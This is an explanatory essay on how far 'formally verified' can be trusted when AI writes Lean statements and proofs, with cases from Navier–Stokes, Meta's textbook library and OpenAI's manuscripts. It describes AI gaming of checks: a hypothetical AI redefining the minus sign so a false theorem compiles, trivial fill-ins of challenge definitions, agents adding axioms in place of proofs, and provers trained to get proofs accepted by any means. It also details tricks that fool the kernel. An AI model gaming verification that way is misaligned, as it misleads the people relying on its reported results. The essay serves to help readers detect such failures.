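# What "formally verified" entitles a non-expert to believe when an AI wrote the formal statement

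## What a proof checker confirms and what it leaves to people

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. People, and now AI systems, write the statement and its proof as code. Well-known proof assistants include Coq, Isabelle and Mizar, but the most widely used is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* explains that no researcher can personally check every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Lean, which was meant to ease this problem, replaces part of that trust with a machine check. Engineers use the same method on software, where the statement to prove describes what a program is supposed to do.

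When a press release calls a result "formally verified", it normally means that a proof assistant has accepted a proof. That is strong evidence for the narrow claim that the proof establishes the statement as written in the proof assistant's language.

### A theorem in Lean, piece by piece

The two lines below come from Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), with a name added to the theorem.

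```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines what `odd` means from here on. `n : Nat` means that n is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and `Prop` marks what follows as a statement, which can be true or false. The rest reads "there is a k such that n equals two times k plus one".

The second line is a theorem. Its name, `three_is_odd`, is an arbitrary label, and its statement is `odd 3`. Everything after the `:=` is the proof, which takes k to be 1 and has Lean check that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

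The kernel, a small part of Lean, then accepts or rejects the finished proof. Freer and Subramanian put the standard version at about 8,000 lines of code. The check is the same whether a person or an AI found the proof, and however they found it. If any step does not follow, the proof fails. Every proof depends on axioms, which are statements that a system takes as true without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an object from any non-empty collection without specifying the object. An author can add others, even false ones, but a single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on.

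The formal statement is the claim as written in the proof assistant, together with every definition it depends on. If the first line had left out the `+ 1`, `odd` would mean even, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of `odd 4`, because it checks the proof against the definition as written. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who think they have proved something, gives a more extreme example of the same mistake. Anyone can write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it without proving anything about the Riemann hypothesis.

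In serious work, most definitions come from Mathlib, the human-reviewed library on which most Lean mathematics is built. It held 127,144 definitions and 266,437 theorems in March 2026, by Freer and Subramanian's count. New research often needs objects that Mathlib does not yet have, so someone has to define them.

The informal claim is the claim in ordinary language, as it appears in a paper, press release or product page. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the informal claim. Otherwise it is a misformalization, whether or not it has been proved. Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematics or requirements into a formal language by an AI. The course notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* distinguish translating proofs from translating statements, two tasks that people often treat as one. Translating a proof is a search problem, and the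 kernel rejects failed attempts. A translated statement has to preserve the meaning of the original, but the kernel rejects a mistranslation only if it isn't valid Lean.

### Four links between the check and the headline

Someone who reads "AI proves X, formally verified" and comes to believe X has relied on four things:

1. The checker accepted the proof.
2. The proof is a proof of this formal statement and not of some other one.
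3. The formal statement is faithful to the informal claim.
4. The informal claim supports the headline that someone has drawn from it.

A machine can settle whether the checker accepted the proof, apart from a small doubt about faults in the software. It can also settle which statement the proof belongs to. A tool called Comparator checks that the submitted proof proves a formal statement that somebody has written down in a safe place. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls Comparator the gold standard, but still lists among the remaining assumptions that nobody made an error in writing down the statement. The manual separates the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean", and its checks all address the first.

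Faithfulness needs judgement because it means comparing a formal statement with a claim in ordinary language. A machine can prove two formal statements equivalent, which is often useful, but somebody still has to judge whether one of them matches the ordinary-language claim. An AI can also give an opinion on the match, which may be good but is not a proof.

Judging whether a headline fits the theorem is a more familiar kind of task. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, checked in Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that the proof concerns fluids driven by an outside force, while most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions without one. For those people, "Navier–Stokes solved" would be the wrong summary even if the formal statement were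 perfectly faithful. Lean also can't judge whether a result is important. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but of no interest to anyone.

All four links held in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude, and that its roughly 17 million lines of Lean were too long for any person to check. Several independently written checkers accepted it. Two comparison tools then established that the statement it proves is identical to the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The statement was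 therefore faithful if Mathlib's definition was, and the library's maintainers had already checked that definition against the mathematics. This allowed the Lean and Mathlib communities to certify that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and they were right to name the two separately.

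The same files also prove a generalized Riemann hypothesis for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but unwire.hk notes that this does not cover every wider version of the conjecture. The headline "Riemann hypothesis proved" is accurate, but "Generalized Riemann hypothesis proved" could mislead readers who don't know which generalization is meant.

### How a subtraction can go wrong

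Now a case where faithfulness fails. Imagine a payments company that makes this informal claim: no purchase can take a customer's balance below zero. The company asks an AI to state and prove it in Lean, and the AI returns:

```
theorem never_below_zero (balance spent : Nat) :
    balance - spent ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The formal statement means that for any two natural numbers, `balance` and `spent`, the balance minus the amount spent is at least zero. This appears to match the claim. The kernel accepts the proof, which uses no unusual axioms, and the company announces that its customers' balances are formally verified.

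But a customer who has 2 euros and spends 3 has a balance of −1 euro. With such an easy counterexample, how can the claim have a proof?

The statement uses `Nat`, Lean's type for natural numbers. Natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean's designers had to choose what subtraction returns when the true answer is below zero, and they chose zero. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example, and by the same rule 2 − 3 = 0. The AI therefore proved that a subtraction which stops at zero never goes below zero. That would be true even if a company's software let every customer overdraw. Anyone who can read the proof can see that it doesn't depend on anything about purchases, because it uses `Nat.zero_le`, the library's name for the fact that zero is less than or equal to every natural number.

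If the company replaces `Nat` with `Int`, Lean's name for the whole numbers including the negative ones, 2 − 3 is −1 again. This makes the statement false, so it has no valid proof. The company could instead keep `Nat` and add the condition that nobody spends more than the balance. The theorem would then be true and closer to ordinary arithmetic, but the company would have assumed what its customers wanted to know.

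This behavior is deliberate. When Weng (2023) asked on the Lean community's forum why 0 − 1 = 0 came out as true, another user explained that the alternative would be to require a proof, at every subtraction, that the second number is no larger than the first, which would make much routine work tedious. Experienced users know the convention and watch for it, but newcomers make mistakes because of it. In *Seeming contradiction*, Ozols (2024) posted a small theorem, accepted by Lean, that an expression containing a subtraction is always at least zero, and observed that for some values it should equal −1. An explanation came three minutes later, but Ozols had noticed the problem by reading the statement and trying some numbers in it, which someone who cannot read the statement could not do.

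The same convention can also turn a true claim into a false one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems used to test AI provers. The original problem compares two sets of numbers. M contains every value of a² + 1 and N every value of b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, M is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and N contains all of these and also 1, so M sits inside N. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so for b = 1, 2 and 3 the subtraction stops at zero and the formula gives 5 each time instead of 2, 1 and 2. N shrinks to 5, 10, 17 and so on. Now N sits inside M, and 2 is in M but not in N, so the statement that a prover is supposed to prove is false.

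This kind of error is less dangerous for someone reading announcements. An AI that tries to prove the false FormalMath statement will fail, which gives people a reason to check the statement. The theorem about balances is proved at once, so nobody is prompted to check it. The kernel therefore filters out misformalizations that make the statement false, but not those that leave it provable, including those that make it much too easy. Only the provable ones can be announced as "formally verified". A statement can go wrong in many other ways, some much harder to spot than a subtraction.

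### Who the non-expert is, and what "licenses belief" means

The security firm zkSecurity's *Lean4 formalization of "A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI"* opens with an example in which Charlie, a non-expert, wants to know whether Alice's cryptography paper is sound. Charlie can rely on the reputation of Bob, an expert who has reviewed the paper, or Alice can supply a Lean proof.

Charlie is close to the non-expert meant here, someone who can read neither the proof nor the formal statement. This may be a policymaker, a journalist, or a scientist from another field. It may also be a very good mathematician who has never learned Lean, and who can judge the informal claim better than almost anyone but can't tell whether the code expresses it. With a Lean proof, Charlie no longer needs Bob to go through the argument line by line, but someone Charlie has some reason to trust must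 still confirm that the theorem in the file is the theorem in the paper. That is a much smaller job, and often means reading one page of code instead of a thousand.

Evidence licenses belief to the degree that it justifies a non-expert's confidence, whether or not the claim is true. The Riemann hypothesis was as true on November 20 as on November 21. But on November 20 a non-expert had only an announcement and a link to some files, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) pointed out that the files' existence did not show that they expressed the intended claim. A day later, two expert communities had said that the files did express it. Someone who was certain on November 20 turned out to be right, but the evidence did not yet justify certainty.

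A proof check also justifies belief only in the particular claim that was proved. A customer of the payments company may be almost sure that Lean accepted a proof of something, but that alone gives the customer no reason to think that an overdraft is impossible.

### Why the question has become pressing

A person who spends months formalizing a theorem by hand rereads the statement many times, because they have to work with it every day. With autoformalization, nobody has to read the statement this closely. AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom Math, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops the proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Human mathematicians write the accompanying explanation afterwards. They may well catch a bad translation then, but the process doesn't require anyone to check the statement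 before the proof exists.

The volume is also more than people can read. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof translated about a million competition problems, according to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, and Goedel-Prover translated 1.64 million. AlphaProof's translations served as training material, so nobody outside the laboratory had to rely on any individual one. But others do cite and build on the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry and neighbouring fields that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. In November 2026, Axiom announced that its AI agents had turned the project's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, as Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

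That is nearly the length of the Riemann hypothesis proof, but people have far more to check. Alpöge's files are meant to prove a handful of results, the main one was already stated in Mathlib, and a reader who is satisfied that the statements are right can ignore the rest. A reference work is meant to provide the statements and definitions themselves. These run to thousands of pages and build on earlier ones, so an unfaithful definition near the beginning could change the meaning of everything that uses it without causing an error message.

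Smaller groups have run into the same shortage of people to check AI output. Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, told teams of ordinary commercial AI agents to make progress on research areas ranging from a single narrow topic to a whole field. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science. By September 2026 the researchers had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimated that checking all of it would take them months.

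## Finding out which claim was checked

When an announcement calls a result "verified", the word may refer to any of four things:

1. the main theorem, which is usually the result in the headline
2. the argument in the accompanying paper, which is the proof that people read
3. every result in a collection, such as a textbook or a batch of papers
4. the importance of the result, or a use that someone claims for it

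A proof assistant can check a main theorem, but it can't check whether a result is important. It checks a written argument only where the formal proof takes the same steps. In a collection of results, it checks only those that have their own formal proofs.

### A wrong proof with a correct translation

People often assume that a check on the theorem is also a check on the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, tested this assumption by giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a bad proof. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. The proof used two false claims, that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative for those values of x. At x = 0, the expression equals 1 but (x − 1)(x + 1)² equals −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

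When asked to write this argument as a Lean proof, the model returned one that Lean accepted, but only because the model had corrected the factors. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1, so their product is not negative either.

The theorem now has a machine-checked proof, but the written proof is still wrong. Someone who received both, with a note that "the proof has been verified in Lean", would probably trust the written proof.

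As Bastounis and colleagues explain, the usual procedure makes this likely. The AI starts with a theorem already stated in Lean and a written proof to use as a guide. It writes a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process compares the Lean proof with the written one. If the written proof contains a mistake, Lean will reject a faithful translation, so the AI can succeed only by departing from the written proof.

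### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

The same question arises for OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force, can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. The company published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof together. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that formalizing the paper by hand would take 132,800 person-hours, compared with OpenAI's 17 hours.

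Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean proof with the paper and found places where they disagree. They treated the proof as a formalization of the whole paper. OpenAI described its files as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, which could mean the main theorem alone or every lemma (intermediate result) used to prove it.

One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operation, written N⁻¹, that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. Given a smooth periodic function F of two variables, N⁻¹ produces a function whose rate of change in that direction is F. The lemma limits how large this new function and its derivatives can be.

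```
Paper:  size of N⁻¹F, up to m derivatives  ≤  C × size of F, up to m + 4 derivatives
Lean:   size of N⁻¹F, up to m derivatives  ≤  K × size of F, up to m + 5 derivatives
```

"Size" means the largest absolute value that the function or any of those derivatives reaches, and C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of five extra derivatives instead of the paper's four.

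The difference comes from how each proof bounds an infinite sum. Both break F into waves and bound each wave's contribution. In the paper, the bound for a wave of frequency k shrinks like 1/k³, which is fast enough to give a finite total over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. In the Lean proof it shrinks like 1/k⁴, and this faster rate requires one more derivative. The paper's argument is short and standard and appears to be correct, but Lean has not checked it.

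The other mismatch is larger. Late in the paper, OpenAI's model has to prove that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. Inequality (10.19) bounds the effect of pressure on their difference at a large distance R from the origin.

```
Paper:  (C/R) × [ (B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4) ]
Lean:   C × [ (B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4) ]
```

B measures how large the difference is in the region out to about R, and A measures how sharply it varies there. A appears only in the Lean version of the bound. The paper has an inequality that limits B in terms of A, but recovering the paper's bound from the Lean one would require limiting A in terms of B. The paper's proof cites a textbook theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operator, which brings A into the bound.

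The theorem still stands because the weaker version of Lemma 8.6 must have been enough for the Lean steps that use it, or the kernel would have rejected them. The check doesn't use the paper's lemmas, so a mistake in one of them couldn't affect the outcome. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and don't claim that the paper contains an error. They argue that the Lean files don't show the paper to be free of errors.

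The gap doesn't matter to a policymaker who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. But the machine-checked version of Lemma 8.6 doesn't cover the case where only four extra derivatives are under control, so a mathematician who applies the paper's lemma in that case can't rely on the formal verification.

Bastounis and colleagues go further in their abstract, writing that this kind of check may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. That seems too strong here. The paper's conclusion is at least true, and Lean has checked any lemma whose formal version matches the written one. Two mismatches in 166 pages also don't show how common mismatches are. Bastounis and colleagues expect to find substantial ones in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but they have examined it only preliminarily. They also prove a general theorem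 about the limits of automatic translation, but the Navier–Stokes comparison doesn't depend on it.

Looking for a mismatch takes little time. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about Lemma 8.6 and the pressure bound, it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. Anyone who wants to rely on one lemma in a long paper can ask a current model the same question and then show the answer to a specialist.

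### Twenty-six textbooks

The word "verified" may be true of many items in a collection and still be misleading about the whole. In May 2026 Meta published a system of AI agents that translates textbooks into Lean. The announcement page, *AutoformBot* (2026), described the output as "a verified library of over 45,000 Lean4 declarations" and 500,000 lines of code, drawn from 26 open-access textbooks.

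A declaration is any named item in a Lean file, such as a theorem from the book, a definition, or a small helper lemma that no textbook contains. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, also gives a more useful count. The agents were supposed to translate 4,007 definitions and results identified in the books, and 2,855 of them, or 71.3%, were counted as successes. The share ranged from 40% for a course on Lie groups to 99% for one on real analysis. No book was complete, so "Meta has formalized 26 textbooks" would overstate even Meta's own figures.

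AI judges graded each translation from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, proof integrity and code quality, and a translation needed only a 3 on each to pass. A theorem could pass even if it relied on an earlier result in the book whose own proof was missing, because the gap counted only against the earlier result. This is a sensible way to measure progress, since it avoids counting the same gap many times, but it means that a "successfully formalized" theorem may depend on something that nobody has proved in Lean.

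Lean users then examined the files, and Bastounis and colleagues quote several of their comments from the Lean community's forum. Jack McCarthy checked a book for which Meta had reported 56% success. Only *Geometry of Manifolds*, with 40 of 72 statements, matches that figure. He could not find one statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry files, where Meta had reported about 60% success. He found that the agents had succeeded on all the material that Mathlib already contained and failed on everything else.

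These are different complaints. If McCarthy is right, the formal statements for his book don't mean what the book means. Nugent's objection would hold even if every successful translation were faithful, because Meta had presented the library as an extension of Mathlib, and proofs of results already in Mathlib add little to it.

Meta's evidence included a review by professional mathematicians who know Lean. They reviewed the translation of one book, Richard Stanley's *Topics in Algebraic Combinatorics*, and judged most of it solid. They rejected the last two results, which rested on axioms that the agents had added in place of proofs, and concluded that "the hardest statements are not formalized faithfully". Rammal and colleagues took the broad agreement between these reviewers and the AI judges as a reason to trust the judges. But the book was one of the smallest, with 39 statements, and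 the judges had passed 95% of them. A good result on this book is weak evidence about other subjects, such as the geometry of manifolds. Rammal and colleagues report that agents sometimes gave a difficult object, such as a manifold, an oversimplified definition, which could make many of the statements that used it unfaithful.

The review also found a real case like the cubic. Stanley's book leaves out a necessary condition in a theorem of Kronecker's, so the theorem as stated there is false. The agents' Lean version includes the condition and is true, so anyone who took the Lean library as a check on the book would have believed a false theorem.

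Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean community "refuted" Meta's claims, but the detailed comments they quote concern two of the 26 books and don't justify dismissing the other 24. The comments still make the word "verified" unhelpful to a non-expert, who can't tell which books resemble Stanley's and which resemble *Geometry of Manifolds*.

Meta had already conceded in its paper that the code was worse than expert-written code, and that nobody should trust AI judges without further evidence. In slides from June, Meta (2026) listed work with Lean experts on faithfulness, cheating and quality control among its next steps. This plan is sensible but doesn't address what McCarthy and Nugent found.

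In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The worry, as with Axiom's translation of the Stacks Project, is that others will build on a flawed library.

### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with Lean code for some of them. It grouped the manuscripts into 372 "result families". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can contain a principal result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

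Slightly under half of the work came with Lean code. The published figures look inconsistent, mostly because they count different things:

- OpenAI's repository gives about 42% of the main results, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.
- About 45% of the papers had some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean.
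- DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, write that Lean verified 162 of the papers.
- A company representative said that about 50% of the results came out without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

DeMillo and Lipton were probably counting families and calling them papers when they gave the figure of 162. That is 22% of the 722 papers but 44% of the 372 families, and the 44% roughly agrees with the other three figures. Some reports, including Mehta's, give a total of 719 manuscripts because OpenAI withdrew three.

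A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't verify its main theorem. According to a passage from the Xena post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not Lech's conjecture.

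That leaves about 252 theorems. If each belongs to a different paper, then around 35% of the 722 papers have Lean code that states their main result. That statement may not be faithful, and according to Xena, nobody had yet tested this code systematically.

OpenAI described the release as containing results at different stages of verification and warned that some of those without Lean proofs might have errors, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It never claimed that the code for those 38 theorems proved the main results. A headline such as "OpenAI releases 722 papers with Lean proofs" could be defended word for word but would omit these qualifications.

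On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Fakti reports that OpenAI said it found the problem in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and correcting claims, hypotheses or a citation in others.

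The Lean-checked papers are probably safer, because the kernel catches a sign error that breaks a proof. But the three withdrawals don't prove it. They all go back to a single mistake, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so one mistake landing at random would more likely than not have fallen among those papers.

Someone interested in one of the 722 papers needs to know whether that paper has Lean code and which theorem the code proves. The overall percentage is little help with either. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have spared readers some of this checking.

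### Whether the result matters

People have to judge whether a result is important, because Lean can't. OpenAI decided which of its results were significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the results. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification in Lean. Some of the questions were so specific that other mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suspected that the model had chosen its own problems.

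DeMillo and Lipton take the argument much further. They hold that a proof is valuable because people can read it, learn its methods and use them elsewhere, so a machine-checked proof that teaches readers nothing has practically no use. This is a reasonable account of why mathematicians want good proofs, but it doesn't work as a general rule, because knowing that a statement is true can be useful in itself. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a correct proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition from all of them, even if nobody read it. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, thought far more highly of OpenAI's release than DeMillo and Lipton did, and said it began "a new era" for mathematics.

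A Lean check also doesn't settle claims about practical use. OpenAI's theorem describes how an idealized fluid can behave under a specially constructed force. It doesn't show that a particular weather forecast or aircraft simulation is wrong, and anyone who claims that one is needs evidence from meteorology or engineering. Companies now also call AI products' answers "verified", and it is worth asking exactly what the checker checked.

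### Questions to put to an announcement

A non-expert can put these questions to a company, a press office or an author without being able to read Lean.

- Which formal theorem do you mean, by file and name? Anyone who has verified a result can answer this in one line. If nobody can, treat the result as unverified for now.
- Does that theorem state the result in the headline? It may be a special case or a step on the way, as with Lech's conjecture.
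- Has anyone compared the formal proof with the written one? This matters to readers who want to use something from inside the paper. They should ask for the formal version of that particular lemma.
- If the claim covers a collection, how many results have formal proofs, out of how many? Ask for the unit as well, since a count of declarations can be ten times a count of textbook results.
- Is the result I care about one of them, and does it depend on anything that still lacks a proof?
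- Who compared the formal statements with the originals, and how many did they read? "AI judges, and people for one book out of 26" is a very different answer from "two specialists, all of them".
- Who says that the result is important, apart from the people announcing it?

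## Confirming that the machine check can be relied on

A reader who knows which theorem an announcement refers to still needs to know whether Lean accepted a complete proof of it. The usual evidence is that the code "compiles", meaning that Lean processed it without reporting an error. But code can compile even if the proof has missing steps, relies on extra assumptions, or proves a different theorem from the one on the screen.

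How much more to ask for depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which trick the user or exploit a bug. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. Even an AI without bad intentions can fit this category, because if its training rewarded it whenever Lean accepted a proof, it may have learned to get proofs accepted by whatever means worked.

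### Missing steps and added axioms

Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof that isn't finished. This is useful while work is under way, but it can hide a gap:

```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem headline : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper

#print axioms headline
-- 'headline' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean warns about the `sorry` in `helper`. But it shows two blue ticks, its sign for an accepted proof, beside `headline`, because `headline` follows from `helper`. In a project with thousands of files, the warning is easy to miss.

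`#print axioms` lists every axiom the theorem relies on, and if the list includes `sorryAx`, a proof is missing somewhere in the theorem or the results it uses. A complete proof uses at most the three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. An added axiom can be legitimate, such as when a proof relies on an earlier result that would be too hard to formalize. But Jason Rute, writing in December 2025 on the forum where Weng had asked about subtraction, thought that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

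An outsider can ask for the list of axioms, which is one line of text. The list is good protection against honest mistakes but weaker against deliberate tricks, because Lean files can contain programs that run during the build and can interfere with what Lean reports.

### A rebuild by someone else

Lean has a new release every month and Mathlib changes daily, so a file that compiles on its author's computer may fail on another computer, or on the same one a year later. The Lean community's checklist includes supplying a complete project, which records the exact version of Lean and every library so that others can repeat the build.

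A rebuild catches proofs that work only on the author's machine. The person doing it should also confirm that the build includes the main theorem, because Lean normally builds only the files that a project's main file refers to, and a build can succeed without checking that theorem. A tool called lean4checker can then recheck the stored proofs with the kernel, which catches theorems that a program added without a kernel check.

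An outsider should look for a public link to the project, a fixed version number, and a named person outside the original team who has rebuilt it, and should not accept a screenshot of blue ticks instead.

### Comparing the statement with a stored copy

A Lean file can change the meaning of ordinary symbols. Suppose the payments company from the earlier example asks an AI to prove the `Int` version of its statement, which is false. The AI could return a file in which the minus sign means a subtraction that stops at zero. The theorem would compile and look exactly as the company wrote it.

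Comparator rules this out. The company keeps its own statement in one file, called the challenge, and the AI's proof goes in another. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, Comparator then works as follows:

1. It builds the AI's file in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where hostile code can do little damage.
2. It exports the result as plain data.
3. It checks that everything used in the statement has the same definition in both files.
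4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
5. It sends the proof to Lean's kernel.

The altered minus sign would fail at step 3. But if the company had stored its original statement, which uses `Nat`, Comparator would have accepted the useless proof.

Some challenges also leave a definition for the prover to fill in. If the question is whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, for example, the prover is supposed to fill in "true" or "false". It could instead fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, and then prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when it holds. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation calls for an additional check of every such answer, possibly by a person.

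The Lean manual recommends Comparator only for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. An AI's solution to a famous problem seems to merit the same check if nobody has read the proof. An outsider can ask to see the challenge file and ask who wrote it. The writer should be someone other than the AI that found the proof. Some results also have a public record. For example, Comparator automatically checks every solution on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*.

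### Kernels that other people wrote

A flawed proof can pass all of these checks if the kernel itself has a bug. The remedy is to run the proof through another kernel, preferably one that different people wrote from scratch. The Hindustan Times explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another. The best-known alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

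Comparator can run a second kernel, nanoda, alongside Lean's, but this is optional and the documentation's sample settings leave it off. "It passed Comparator" may therefore mean that only one kernel accepted the proof. An outsider should ask which kernels and versions ran.

Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers, listed 36 of them in late November 2026, counting variants of the same program. Fifteen, including Lean's kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97 of the site's invalid proofs. This is good evidence that they catch known tricks, but weaker evidence that they would catch new ones. The 36 checkers are also not all independent of one another. Lean4lean, for instance, derives directly from Lean's own kernel and is "not really an independent implementation", according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*.

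Checkers sometimes disagree about a sound proof. The Arena's tests include OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which 27 of the 36 checkers accepted. Eight gave no verdict, and one, lean4lean, rejected it. The Arena classes the proof as valid and counts the rejection as lean4lean's error. A rejection by one checker is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the theorem is false.

### The Collatz "disproof"

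In July 2026, two kernels accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI help. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it. Leonardo de Moura explained what had happened in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

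The false proof needed two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the copy used was a week old and failed to check a name elsewhere. The proof put something in the part Lean's kernel skipped, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted it.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the bug could have produced a false proof of any theorem. The Lean team pushed a fix one hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that the bug also worked in Comparator with Lean's kernel alone, so that check would not have caught it.

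Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix was a week old. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report. Either way, anyone who runs an old version is still exposed to a published bug.

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two bugs in two programs, but that both programs must be up to date. This looks slightly optimistic given a case from the following month. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported another bug in Lean's kernel, and nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) adds that lean4lean probably did not have this bug, even though it is less independent than nanoda.

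People have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case.

### Faults outside the kernel

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a machine check to be reliable. It includes the kernel and the axioms, and can include the hardware and the compiler, which turns Lean code into machine code.

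*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows why the machine check needs confirming. It presents a very short Lean "proof" with blue ticks beside it, whereas Anthropic's genuine formalization of the theorem has 13 million lines.

Lean can do a calculation step by step from the definitions, or it can run compiled code and accept the result. While trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6, Trail of Bits found a text-handling function for which the two methods disagreed. For a tiny piece of text at an impossibly distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave back the whole text. A proof that uses both results can show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

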